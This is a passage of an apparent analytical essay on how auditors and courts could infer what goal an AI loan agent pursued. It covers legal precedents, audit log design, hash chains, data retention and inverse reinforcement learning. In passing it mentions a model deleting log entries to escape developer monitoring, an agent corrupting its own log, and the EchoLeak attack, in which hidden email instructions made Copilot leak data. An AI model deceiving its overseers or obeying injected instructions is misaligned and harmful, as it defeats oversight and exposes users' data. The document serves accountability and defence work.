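Courts have dealt with software and intention before. In *United States v. Coscia*, decided on appeal in 2017, the offence was spoofing, which US law defines as placing a bid or offer on a futures market with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. Michael Coscia had hired a programmer to write trading software. The software placed a small order that Coscia wanted filled and several large orders on the other side of the market. The large orders made it look as if prices were about to move, which drew other traders to the small order. The software then cancelled the large orders within a fraction of a second.

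Placing and cancelling orders is legal and common, so the prosecution had to prove what Coscia intended when his software placed them. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work as decoys. The software's design and the trading records supported this testimony. The software cancelled the large orders as soon as another trader filled part of one. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled roughly a third of Coscia's small orders but fewer than one in a thousand of the large ones. Coscia pointed out that other traders also use orders that cancel themselves. The appeal court replied that those traders want their orders to go through under certain conditions, while Coscia's software was built to avoid that.

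The court was trying to establish what Coscia intended, so it did not need to ask what the software was trying to do. The software was evidence of his intention because it showed what he had ordered.

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned knowledge rather than purpose. B2C2 traded automatically on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off outside prices and removed most orders from the market. B2C2's program lacked the data it needed to set a price, so it used a fallback price its programmer had written in, ten bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine's software then forced the sale of other customers' holdings at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

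Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake about the price that B2C2 had known about. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew and had in mind when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned up to the time of the trades. They found that he had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when data was missing, not to exploit another trader's mistake, and B2C2 won. One judge, Lord Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

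### A model nobody wrote line by line

The majority in *Quoine* relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The trial judge had left more autonomous systems for later cases. Language models differ from the *Quoine* program mainly because nobody wrote the rule they follow. They also usually involve some randomness, but an engineer can switch it off and make their output much more repeatable. The programmer's state of mind was informative in *Quoine* because he had chosen the fallback price himself and could explain the choice, whereas nobody at the loan agent's supplier chose what the agent would do with a doubtful application at 10:42.

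Parts of the method still apply. An investigator can collect the instructions, the reward used in training, the emails about both, and the results of pre-release tests. If the lender had told its supplier to build an agent that declines doubtful cases whenever the queue gets long, the case would look much like *Coscia*. The idea in *Quoine* that knowledge can be acquired after the program is written may be even more useful. A lender that saw refusals rise before every hourly deadline and left the agent running knew something about the agent's behaviour, even if nobody had planned it.

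The inference from behaviour to a human plan fails for a trained agent. The pattern of cancelled orders was strong evidence of Coscia's intention because the software did what he had specified. A trained agent's pattern of hurried refusals might reflect the lender's deadline, a habit from training, or a misreading of the instructions. The supplier's engineers could all testify truthfully that they never intended the refusals. If a rule requires someone to have intended the result, an investigator who looked no further might find no one responsible.

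### Whose purpose should count

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should treat AI programs as lacking intentions and hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards of behaviour. The law already does something similar when it holds employers liable for harm that their employees cause at work. A company can pay damages and change its product, which a model cannot choose to do. Under this approach, a company also could not excuse itself by blaming software whose motives nobody can examine.

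A statute that still requires intent can be hard to apply, because the developer of the language model, the supplier of the agent and the lender may each know only part of the information needed to predict the refusal. Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) warned that intent tests can fail when nobody, including its creators, can explain how an AI system reaches its decisions.

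The alternative is to ask what goal the system itself was acting on. This need not mean that the system has a mind or deserves blame. Under the counterfactual definition of intention, an investigator would ask whether the model would still have deleted the log entries if the developer's monitoring had been certain to miss the forbidden action anyway. The practical objection is that no established method can reliably answer such questions about language models, so a court that made liability depend on the answer might be deciding cases on weak evidence.

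The deception clause in SB 53 is hard to apply without some version of this second approach. The developer is the target of the deception, so the purpose can't be the developer's. Attributing the model's conduct to the developer would mean that the company had deceived itself to escape its own controls. Investigators must therefore either look at what the model was pursuing or rely on the effects of its conduct.

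That does not make the model legally responsible. The developer must file the report, and New York and Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. A sensible approach would use the system's operative goal to classify and understand an event, and the conduct of the people involved to decide who is responsible for it.

### When the aim doesn't matter, and when it does

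Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof that it intended the harm or was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If a delivery robot controlled by an AI system hits someone, the court can decide the claim without knowing whether the system was prioritizing speed or had misclassified the person as a shadow.

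The directive would not help the applicant behind 4417, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan. EU discrimination law might help if the agent refused applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits practices that seem neutral but put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage compared with others. The applicant would not have to show that the lender or its agent meant to discriminate.

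The system's aim can become relevant again in the defence. The lender may justify such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The obvious defence is that the agent was assessing default risk. If H2 is true and the agent was clearing the queue, default risk didn't drive the refusals. The lender would then have to defend speed as the aim and explain why it could not have used a longer deadline instead. Intention can also affect the penalty. Under the AI Act, authorities setting fines consider, among other factors, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, though this refers to the company's conduct.

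Even when liability is settled, someone has to fix the system and work out who else it has harmed:

- **Under H1**, the agent was assessing risk, so the lender should check whether its risk assessment is sound. Changing the deadline would achieve nothing.
- **Under H2**, the lender should remove the deadline or tell the agent that referral takes priority, and reopen doubtful applications that the agent declined late in each hour.
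- **Under H3**, it should correct the information about the referral desk, and reopen the cases that the agent declined while it had the wrong status.

A court could order the lender to reconsider only application 4417 without choosing between these hypotheses, but a regulator that wanted to prevent further wrongful refusals would have to choose. If the regulator accepted H3 when H2 was true, the lender would repair a status message that had never affected the decision, and the agent would go on declining doubtful applications before every deadline.

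## What to record and how to keep it trustworthy

The minimal log entry for application 4417 fits every explanation of the refusal, so an auditor needs a fuller record. The lender has to start keeping one before anything goes wrong, because nobody can reliably recreate it later.

### The fields an auditor needs

| Field | Question it answers | For application 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and permissions, with version numbers | What had the lender told the agent to do, and what could it do? | Did the hourly deadline apply that morning? |
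| Exact context at each step | What information did the agent have when it acted? | Did its context list the referral desk as open or closed? |
| Tool calls with arguments and results, including failed calls | What did the agent do, and what came back? | Did it try to refer 4417 before declining it? |
| Messages from other agents | Did another system influence the choice? | Had another agent asked it to hurry? |
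| Human approvals | Who agreed to what, and when? | Had anyone approved refusals without referral? |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which system made the choice, and could someone run it again? | Had the supplier changed the model since May? |
| Reasoning text | How did the agent describe its options? | Did it mention risk, the queue or the desk? |
| A timestamp for each action | In what order did things happen? | Did it check the desk before it decided? |

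The context needs particular care because it can differ from the transcript. In a long run, agent software often replaces older text with a summary to save space, and the model then works from the summary. The transcript might include a 9:15 message saying the referral desk would be open all day, even though that message was no longer in the context at 10:42. The lender therefore has to save the exact text that its software sent to the model at each step. It also has to save the documents the agent read, because if someone later updates the applicant's file, a pointer to it will no longer show what the agent saw.

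Sampling settings control how random a model's word choices are, and an auditor needs them to run the model again under the same conditions. Each action also needs an identifier that appears in every system's log, so that the auditor can match the agent's query about the referral desk with the desk's record of it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes logging the result of every automatic permission check and the chain of delegation behind each call. An auditor could then trace an action back to the person who authorised the task. In a 2026 industry survey the paper cites, only 28% of organisations could do this across all their systems.

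A log entry showing human approval can be misleading. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. For one such email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server has no record of a permission. If the server's log is complete, the agent broke the policy at least once.

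Surapani and colleagues explain that a digitally signed permission proves that the holder of a particular key authorised something, but not that they intended the specific result. For example, a manager who approved "clear the queue by eleven" may not have meant to approve refusals without referral. To judge what the manager meant, the auditor needs the text that the manager saw.

### What investigators ask for

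Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and work back to the records an investigator would need. They group the causes as follows:

- **System factors** come from training and design, such as flawed training data or a badly written system prompt.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, such as conflicting tasks, a broken tool or false information.
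- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not assume that the agent has a mind.

One incident can involve all of these. Under H3, the referral desk's false status is a contextual factor. If the agent also overlooked a correction further down the page, it made a cognitive error, which training may have made more likely.

Ezell and colleagues want investigators who are looking for the causes to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning. The tool information should include the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. An auditor could then compare the referral desk's real status with the status the agent received.

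Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public information about EchoLeak does not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The output would be the same either way. They conclude that investigators would need detailed logs and the model's reasoning to find out.

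The auditability principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus has a shorter list: inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. But it is more specific about the reasoning, which should cover how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Rejected plans would be especially useful for 4417. If the agent wrote that it rejected referral because the desk was closed, that would support H3, whereas a lack of time as the reason would support H2.

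Software can log a rejected plan only if the model wrote it down. A supplier could require the agent to list its options before every decision, but this would change how the agent works, and the list might not match what influenced the choice.

Ezell and colleagues ask for far more about the system itself, including training data, learning methods, a log of changes for each version, and access to the version involved in the incident. An auditor who wants to know why the agent declined 4417 could learn much of the answer from the records on the Singapore list. An auditor who suspects that training made the agent tend to hurry would need the records Ezell and colleagues ask for, and the model's developer, not the lender, would have to supply most of them.

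### Measuring the gaps in a log

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose ways to measure how much of an agent's activity a record preserves. They start from a list of relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, and the fields an auditor would need to reconstruct the external effect of each one. They then define two measures:

- **Action Coverage Rate** = relevant actions with at least one field in the record ÷ all relevant actions
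- **Record Fidelity** = the average, over the actions in the record, of (required fields present ÷ required fields)

If the agent took no relevant actions, both measures equal 1 by convention. If it took relevant actions but the record contains none of them, Record Fidelity is 0.

Suppose the loan agent took ten relevant actions around 10:42, and that each one requires a time, a tool name, arguments and a result. The lender's log has the following gaps:

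| Action | Missing from the log | Required fields present |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open application 4416 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| 2. Retrieve credit history for 4416 | Arguments | 3 of 4 |
| 3. Submit decision on 4416 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| 4. Check length of queue | Arguments and result | 2 of 4 |
| 5. Open application 4417 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| 6. Retrieve credit history for 4417 | Arguments | 3 of 4 |
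| 7. Check status of referral desk | The whole entry | 0 of 4 |
| 8. Submit decision on 4417 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| 9. Open application 4418 | Nothing | 4 of 4 |
| 10. Retrieve credit history for 4418 | Arguments | 3 of 4 |

The log includes nine of the ten actions, so its Action Coverage Rate is 0.9. Five of the nine have all their fields, three have three-quarters of them and one has half. Record Fidelity is therefore (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 9, or about 0.86. An auditor needs both numbers, because a log that listed all ten actions by tool name alone would score 1 for coverage but only 0.25 for fidelity.

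These scores look good, but the log omits the length of the queue, which is evidence about H2, and the status of the desk, which is evidence about H3. For those two actions alone, coverage and fidelity are both 0.5. An auditor would learn more by calculating the measures for the actions that matter to the dispute than for the whole log.

Nobody can calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because the rate depends on how many actions the agent really took. Here, the auditor might know about the desk check only because the desk's own server logged the query.

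Even perfect scores would not show why the agent declined 4417, because the required fields are only those needed to reconstruct an action's external effect. They leave out the model's reasoning and most of its context. An auditor investigating the agent's aims could add both to the required fields. Record Fidelity would then fall from 0.86 to 0.57 if the log contained neither for any action.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the record never contains, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the record includes. The lender's rule on referring doubtful applications is one example, because it depends on the agent's own risk rating.

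Other measures in the same paper cover whole phases of a run, such as retries and approvals. An agent that declined 4417 after three failed attempts to refer it behaved differently from one that never tried, but a log that records only successful calls would be the same for both.

### How existing agent systems compare

Nian and colleagues compared 11 published tools and frameworks and found none that met all their conditions for an audit. Only two made tampering with their records detectable. The records often omitted retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents.

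They also cite a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which reported 617 security weaknesses and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The scan looked for security problems in code, so its results are weak evidence of how well the projects keep records. Some of the same researchers also developed the scanning software. When they used a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of its 680 initial findings as probable false positives.

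The group has more direct evidence that better records are practical. Aegis, another of its tools, checks each tool call before it runs and logs the tool's name, the arguments, the output, the time and whether it allowed the call. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Independent tests would make this result more convincing, but a lender would still find it hard to argue that logging arguments and results slows its agent down too much. Aegis is less useful for answering questions about an agent's aims, because its logs don't include the model's context or reasoning.

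### Protecting the record from later changes

A full record is of little use if the agent or the lender could have altered it. If the agent writes its own log, the fault or hidden instruction that caused a bad decision can also corrupt the record of it. The lender should run the recorder on a separate system that copies each request and result as it passes between the agent, the model and the tools. The agent should not have permission to write to the recorder's files.

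The recorder then needs append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Someone could still alter the text of an entry, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. Aegis uses SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on its text and the previous entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for instance, describes a permission system that calculates each hash from the previous hash and the entry's contents and position in the sequence.

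The example below uses a much simpler rule than SHA-256. The rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the numbers for the entries are arbitrary.

| Entry | Number for the entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:41:05, queue: 38 waiting | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. 10:41:30, referral desk: closed | 87 | 7 × 412 + 87 = 2971 | 971 |
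| 3. 10:42:00, application 4417: declined | 655 | 7 × 971 + 655 = 7452 | 452 |

Suppose the desk was really open, and someone at the lender later changes "closed" to "open" in entry 2 to hide the faulty message. If the number for the new text is 91, the hash should be 975, because 7 × 412 + 91 = 2975. The log still contains 971, so a check fails at entry 2.

The person could replace 971 with 975 and recalculate entry 3, which gives 7 × 975 + 655 = 7480 and a final hash of 480. This would make the chain consistent again. An auditor who had received the original final hash, 452, on 3 June would notice the difference, but an auditor who had only the altered log would find nothing wrong.

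Deleting the end of the log is just as easy to miss. Without entry 3, the chain ends at 971 and passes every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that the checker therefore needs both the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source. In the system's current release, one administrator controls both the log and the checker. The chain therefore reveals accidental damage and tampering by less privileged users, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

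The usual remedy is to send the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that locks its contents or a transparency log, which is an append-only public record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) uses a blockchain but notes that trusted timestamping services and other methods can provide similar properties. It also warns that an append-only log run by the operator still requires trusting the operator. For the lender, an hourly message to its outside auditor might be enough. The auditor would learn nothing about the applicants from the hash. If the messages went out on the hour, though, the lender could still alter the entry undetected in the 18 minutes between the refusal and the next message.

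The recorder can also sign its entries with a digital key, which lets outsiders check them without relying on the lender's systems. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later covers only the period after signing. If the lender signs the June log in September, an auditor can tell that nobody has changed it since then, but not whether anyone changed it in July.

### What a hash chain can't prove

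If an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash, a hash chain can prove that nobody has changed the log since that party received it, but not that the entries were true or complete when the recorder made them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its guarantees. If the recorder never received the agent's query to the referral desk, the chain would still pass every check.

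An entry can also accurately record what the agent received and still be false. If the desk was open but its software sent the agent the word "closed", the entry "referral desk: closed" is an example. To assess H3, the auditor needs to know both that the desk was open and that the agent received "closed".

To check for missing or false entries, the auditor has to compare the log with records from other systems. In the invented firm that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent's log, the permission server and the mail gateway each have their own entry for one email, and the entries agree on the recipient and the attachment. In the loan case, the credit bureau would have a record of requests for credit histories, the referral desk of status queries, and the lender's loan system of decisions. An auditor could check the agent's tool calls fairly thoroughly against these records.

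There is no similar check for the agent's context and reasoning. Only the lender's recorder and the model provider receive them, so the provider may have the only independent copy of the most direct evidence about the agent's aims.

### When the provider withholds the reasoning

Some model providers give customers a summary of the reasoning text, or only the final answer, instead of the raw text. If the agent wrote two pages about the applicant's income and one sentence about the deadline, a summary might mention only the income, which would make H2 look less likely than it should. The lender should label summaries as such in its log, so that nobody later mistakes them for everything the model wrote.

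Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records, including the reasoning, and provide them to investigators on request. A developer that worries about competitors copying the reasoning could still let an investigator read it in confidence. The investigator would first have to identify the right run. When OpenAI's users report a problem, for example, they can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the logs. A lender should save the provider's identifier with every request it makes, although the identifier is only useful while the provider still has the text.

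### How long providers keep the data

The table shows the main terms for businesses that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. These terms come from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's guide to API data. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider promises not to store the customer's content.

| Service | What the provider keeps by default | Under a zero-retention agreement |
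|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard API | No prompts or outputs, except for 30 days with certain models | Nothing after it returns the response, with exceptions for flagged content and legal holds |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Transcripts, until the customer deletes them | The agreement doesn't apply, unless the customer hosts the agents |
| OpenAI's Responses API | Responses for at least 30 days, and abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | No customer content, with limited exceptions |
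| OpenAI's agents service | Stored data from the task until the customer deletes it, and abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days | The agreement doesn't apply |

Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for models including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI may keep abuse-monitoring logs for longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm.

If an applicant learned of the refusal in June and complained in September, the provider would therefore have deleted most of its copies by then. The lender might still have a transcript if it had used one of the agent services and not deleted the transcript. If the lender had chosen zero retention, perhaps to protect its borrowers' privacy, it would have nothing from the provider. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its automatic safety checks, which might show whether its software had flagged the request, but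 not what the agent read or wrote.

Providers also change their terms, so the auditor needs the version in force on the day of the decision. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* stated that the company deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions.

The simplest remedy is for the lender to copy everything as it arrives. OpenAI similarly keeps its compliance logs for business customers for only 30 days and advises customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. The lender's own copy also makes it easier to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum once that applies.

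Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers and the companies using agents keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. Developers and companies could keep logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as with agents that help people make financial decisions. Ezell and colleagues also want strict limits on who can get zero retention. These limits would preserve more evidence, but they would also mean storing the data of many people who never have a complaint.

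### Personal data in the log

The context for 4417 probably includes the applicant's income, debts and address. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets companies keep only the personal data they need for a specific purpose, and only for as long as they need it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with such rules, but leave the problem open. A lender can't resolve the conflict by keeping everything forever or by deleting everything after a week.

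One partial solution is to encrypt the personal data and let each reader see only what they need. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and can disclose them one at a time, so a lender could show an auditor the entries about 4417 without revealing the other applications from that morning. For incident reports, Ezell and colleagues suggest a redacted log, with the full version available to investigators.

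Deletion looks incompatible with a hash chain, since removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by separating the contents from the part that the chain protects:

1. The software encrypts the contents of an entry and also calculates a digest of them, which is a hash of the contents alone.
2. It calculates the entry's hash in the chain from the digest and the decision, not from the encrypted contents.
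3. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted contents and marks the entry as redacted.
4. It adds a new entry to the chain recording the redaction.

The chain still passes its checks because the digest has not changed. However, if the contents are easy to guess, such as a date of birth, anyone with the digest can recover them by hashing every possible date and looking for a match. A common precaution is to add a secret random value before hashing and to erase that value along with the contents.

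After the erasure, the lender could still prove that its agent declined 4417 at 10:42. It could no longer show what information the agent had or what it wrote, and the auditor would be left with something like the minimal log. The lender should therefore base the retention period on how long an applicant has to complain or sue. It could also keep the contexts of refusals longer than those of approvals, because applicants are more likely to dispute a refusal.

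### Models that no longer run

An investigator who wants to run the agent again from its recorded context may need the same version of the model and the same surrounding software, as Ezell and colleagues point out. Providers regularly replace their models and sometimes close whole services, as OpenAI did with its interface for generating videos on 24 September 2026. If the provider has retired the model behind the loan agent, nobody can repeat the decision, even with a perfect record of the context. A newer version might respond differently to the same text, so its answer would be weak evidence about the old version.

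The lender should start by logging the exact model version. OpenAI lists models under general names as well as dated ones such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and only a dated name clearly identifies a fixed version. If the agent uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the lender can keep a copy of the weights, the settings and the surrounding software for as long as it keeps the logs.

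A lender using a closed model depends on the provider to keep the version available, and could ask for a contract that guarantees this until the period for complaints has passed. Ezell and colleagues also propose secure access programmes that would let investigators of serious incidents use the model at the developer's offices or through a special interface, but these would help only if the developer had preserved the weights. If the provider announces a retirement date and offers neither option, the lender should run its tests on disputed refusals before that date and save the results with the original record.

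## Inferring a goal from actions alone

If nobody kept the loan agent's reasoning, the auditor has only its actions and must work out which goal would make them sensible. Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this problem for more than 25 years, and their results show fairly clearly how much actions can reveal.

### Reinforcement learning in reverse

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and trains an agent to maximise its total score. The training produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. In an early paper on the method, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested using it to teach skills to machines and to find out what a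 natural system is optimising.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give an algorithm that learns from an expert, such as a driver. They show that it performs almost as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This may be enough for an engineer who wants a car that drives well, but an auditor wants to know the reward function itself.

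### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every situation, the policy's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. As a Brown University (2024) lecture on their paper points out, a reward of zero for everything always qualifies, because no action is then better than another. For application 4417, this solution describes an agent that cared about neither risk nor the queue.

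An auditor can exclude such solutions by choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. But the preference for a wide margin comes from the method, not from the evidence. The method would favour a reward function under which referring 4417 was a serious mistake, even if the agent had been almost indifferent between referring it and not.

Potential-based shaping causes a less obvious ambiguity. Give every state *s* of the world a number Φ(*s*), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add this to its reward:

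γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, because over a whole run the additions cancel out, except for an amount the agent can't influence.

For example, suppose 38 applications are waiting, the agent must deal with all of them, and γ is 1. Let the potential be minus the number still waiting. When the first application leaves the queue, the added reward is (−37) − (−38) = 1, and each of the others also adds 1. The agent therefore earns 38 extra points whether it approves, declines or refers them, and however long it takes. An agent rewarded only for assessing risk would have the same best policy as one that also earned a point for every application it cleared.

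An auditor who recovered the second reward function might report that the agent was partly trying to clear the queue, although those points made no difference to its choices. By contrast, the reward under H2 can change what the agent does because it gives points only for applications cleared before the deadline.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling may alter the best policy. Observing behaviour in different environments can therefore help to tell rewards apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) cites two studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. An auditor could similarly compare the loan agent's decisions on days with and without an hourly deadline.

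### When the agent may not be rational

More data helps much less if the agent might be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They wrote about machines that try to learn what people want, but the basic argument applies to any agent.

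With no restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits every behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Each explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* with the reward −*R* behaves exactly like *p* with *R*, since the two minus signs cancel.

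In the loan case, the agent might want to avoid bad loans and be good at it, or it might want to make bad loans and always pick the worst way to get them. It would make the same decision on every application either way. Watching it for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the agent's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original, because it only adds minus signs to the planner and the reward. Some useless explanations are among the simplest, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe the agent's particular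 biases.

The claim about realistic explanations is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence about how complicated human biases are, so it may not hold for a language model. Their results on simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is very short. The argument that opposites fit the same behaviour doesn't depend on evidence about people or a measure of simplicity.

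No auditor would seriously suspect the loan agent of trying to make bad loans and failing every time, but H2 and H3 are a more realistic version of the same problem. H3 combines the reward from H1 with a planner that has a false belief about the referral desk, while H2 combines a different reward with a planner that doesn't have that fault. Either combination leads the agent to decline a doubtful application without referring it.

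### The loan case in numbers

Suppose the auditor starts with odds of 9 to 1 for H1 over H2, based on experience with similar agents. If these are the only two explanations considered, H2 has a probability of 0.10. After each piece of evidence, the auditor updates the odds using Bayes' rule, multiplying them by the probability of the evidence under H1 divided by its probability under H2.

The decline of 4417 comes first. The minimal log doesn't show whether the application was doubtful, so suppose the entry is equally likely under H1 and H2. The auditor then multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability of H2 stays at 0.10.

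The auditor then finds three other applications that the agent declined without referral in the last minutes before 11:00. The lender's staff have since reviewed them and agree that all three were borderline. Suppose the agent would leave such a case unreferred with probability 0.2 under H1 and 0.8 under H2. Then:

- Each case multiplies the odds for H2 by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.
- Together they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.
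- The odds for H2 over H1 go from 1 to 9 to 64 to 9.
- The probability of H2 is 64 ÷ (64 + 9), or about 0.88.

Three ordinary log entries have made an initially unlikely explanation the most probable one. But the auditor has left out H3. An agent that believed the desk was closed would also have left these cases unreferred. If H3 also gives each case a probability of 0.8, and starts out as likely as H2, they both end at about 0.47 and H1 falls to 0.07. Ten such cases would all but rule out H1 and leave H2 and H3 at about 0.5 each. More logs of this kind can't show which of the two is right, because each new entry multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

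The 0.88 also depends on the other assumptions:

| Change to the calculation | Probability of H2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| H3 included, starting equal to H2 | 0.47 |
| Starting odds of 99 to 1 for H1 over H2 | 0.39 |
| The three cases count as only one | 0.31 |
| Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.27 |

The fourth row is a real possibility. Multiplying by 4 three times assumes that, under each explanation, the decisions were independent. If all three decisions came from one run, the agent's context may have included its first refusal when it made the other two, and it may have repeated itself.

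The probabilities are also hard to estimate. The auditor could estimate the 0.2 from the agent's record in periods without deadline pressure, provided the agent really was assessing risk then. The 0.8 is closer to a guess, because nobody has a record of this agent when it was known to be clearing the queue.

Applications from earlier in the hour might distinguish H2 from H3. If the desk's status was wrong all morning, H3 predicts unreferred cases at 10:05 too, while H2 predicts more of them towards the deadline. If the status went wrong only at 10:40, both predict much the same pattern for the whole hour. Re-running the agent with the correct status would be a more direct test.

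### The Alignment Auditor

The loan calculation compares explanations that a person wrote down. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a program that starts with a whole family of possible objectives and tries to narrow it. To check the answer, they chose the objective themselves. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to write less toxic text, as scored by an automatic toxicity classifier, and then tried to recover that objective from the models' output. The method works as follows:

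1. Give the same prompt to the original model and the trained one, and pair their replies of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Convert each reply *o* into a list of numbers φ(*o*), using the model's internal representation of the text. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·φ(*o*), where θ is the list of weights.
3. Assume that the trained model's reply *o*⁺ is better than the original's reply *o*⁻ with probability σ(αθ·(φ(*o*⁺) − φ(*o*⁻))). The function σ converts any number into a probability, and α is a constant.
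4. Start with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, and use the pairs to update the curves.
5. Do this for five batches of pairs, starting each time from the curves that the previous batch produced.

If the curves are still wide at the end, many different objectives remain possible. Bou and colleagues tested seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They also tried to recover a second objective, giving more helpful replies. The table shows results for the two Llama models. The last column is the chance that the inferred reward ranks a good text above a bad one when each is scored on its own. Guessing would give 50% and 0.50.

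| Objective | Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Good text ranked above bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Less toxic | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| More helpful | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| More helpful | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The method clearly recovered something about both objectives, and the larger model helped noticeably only with toxicity.

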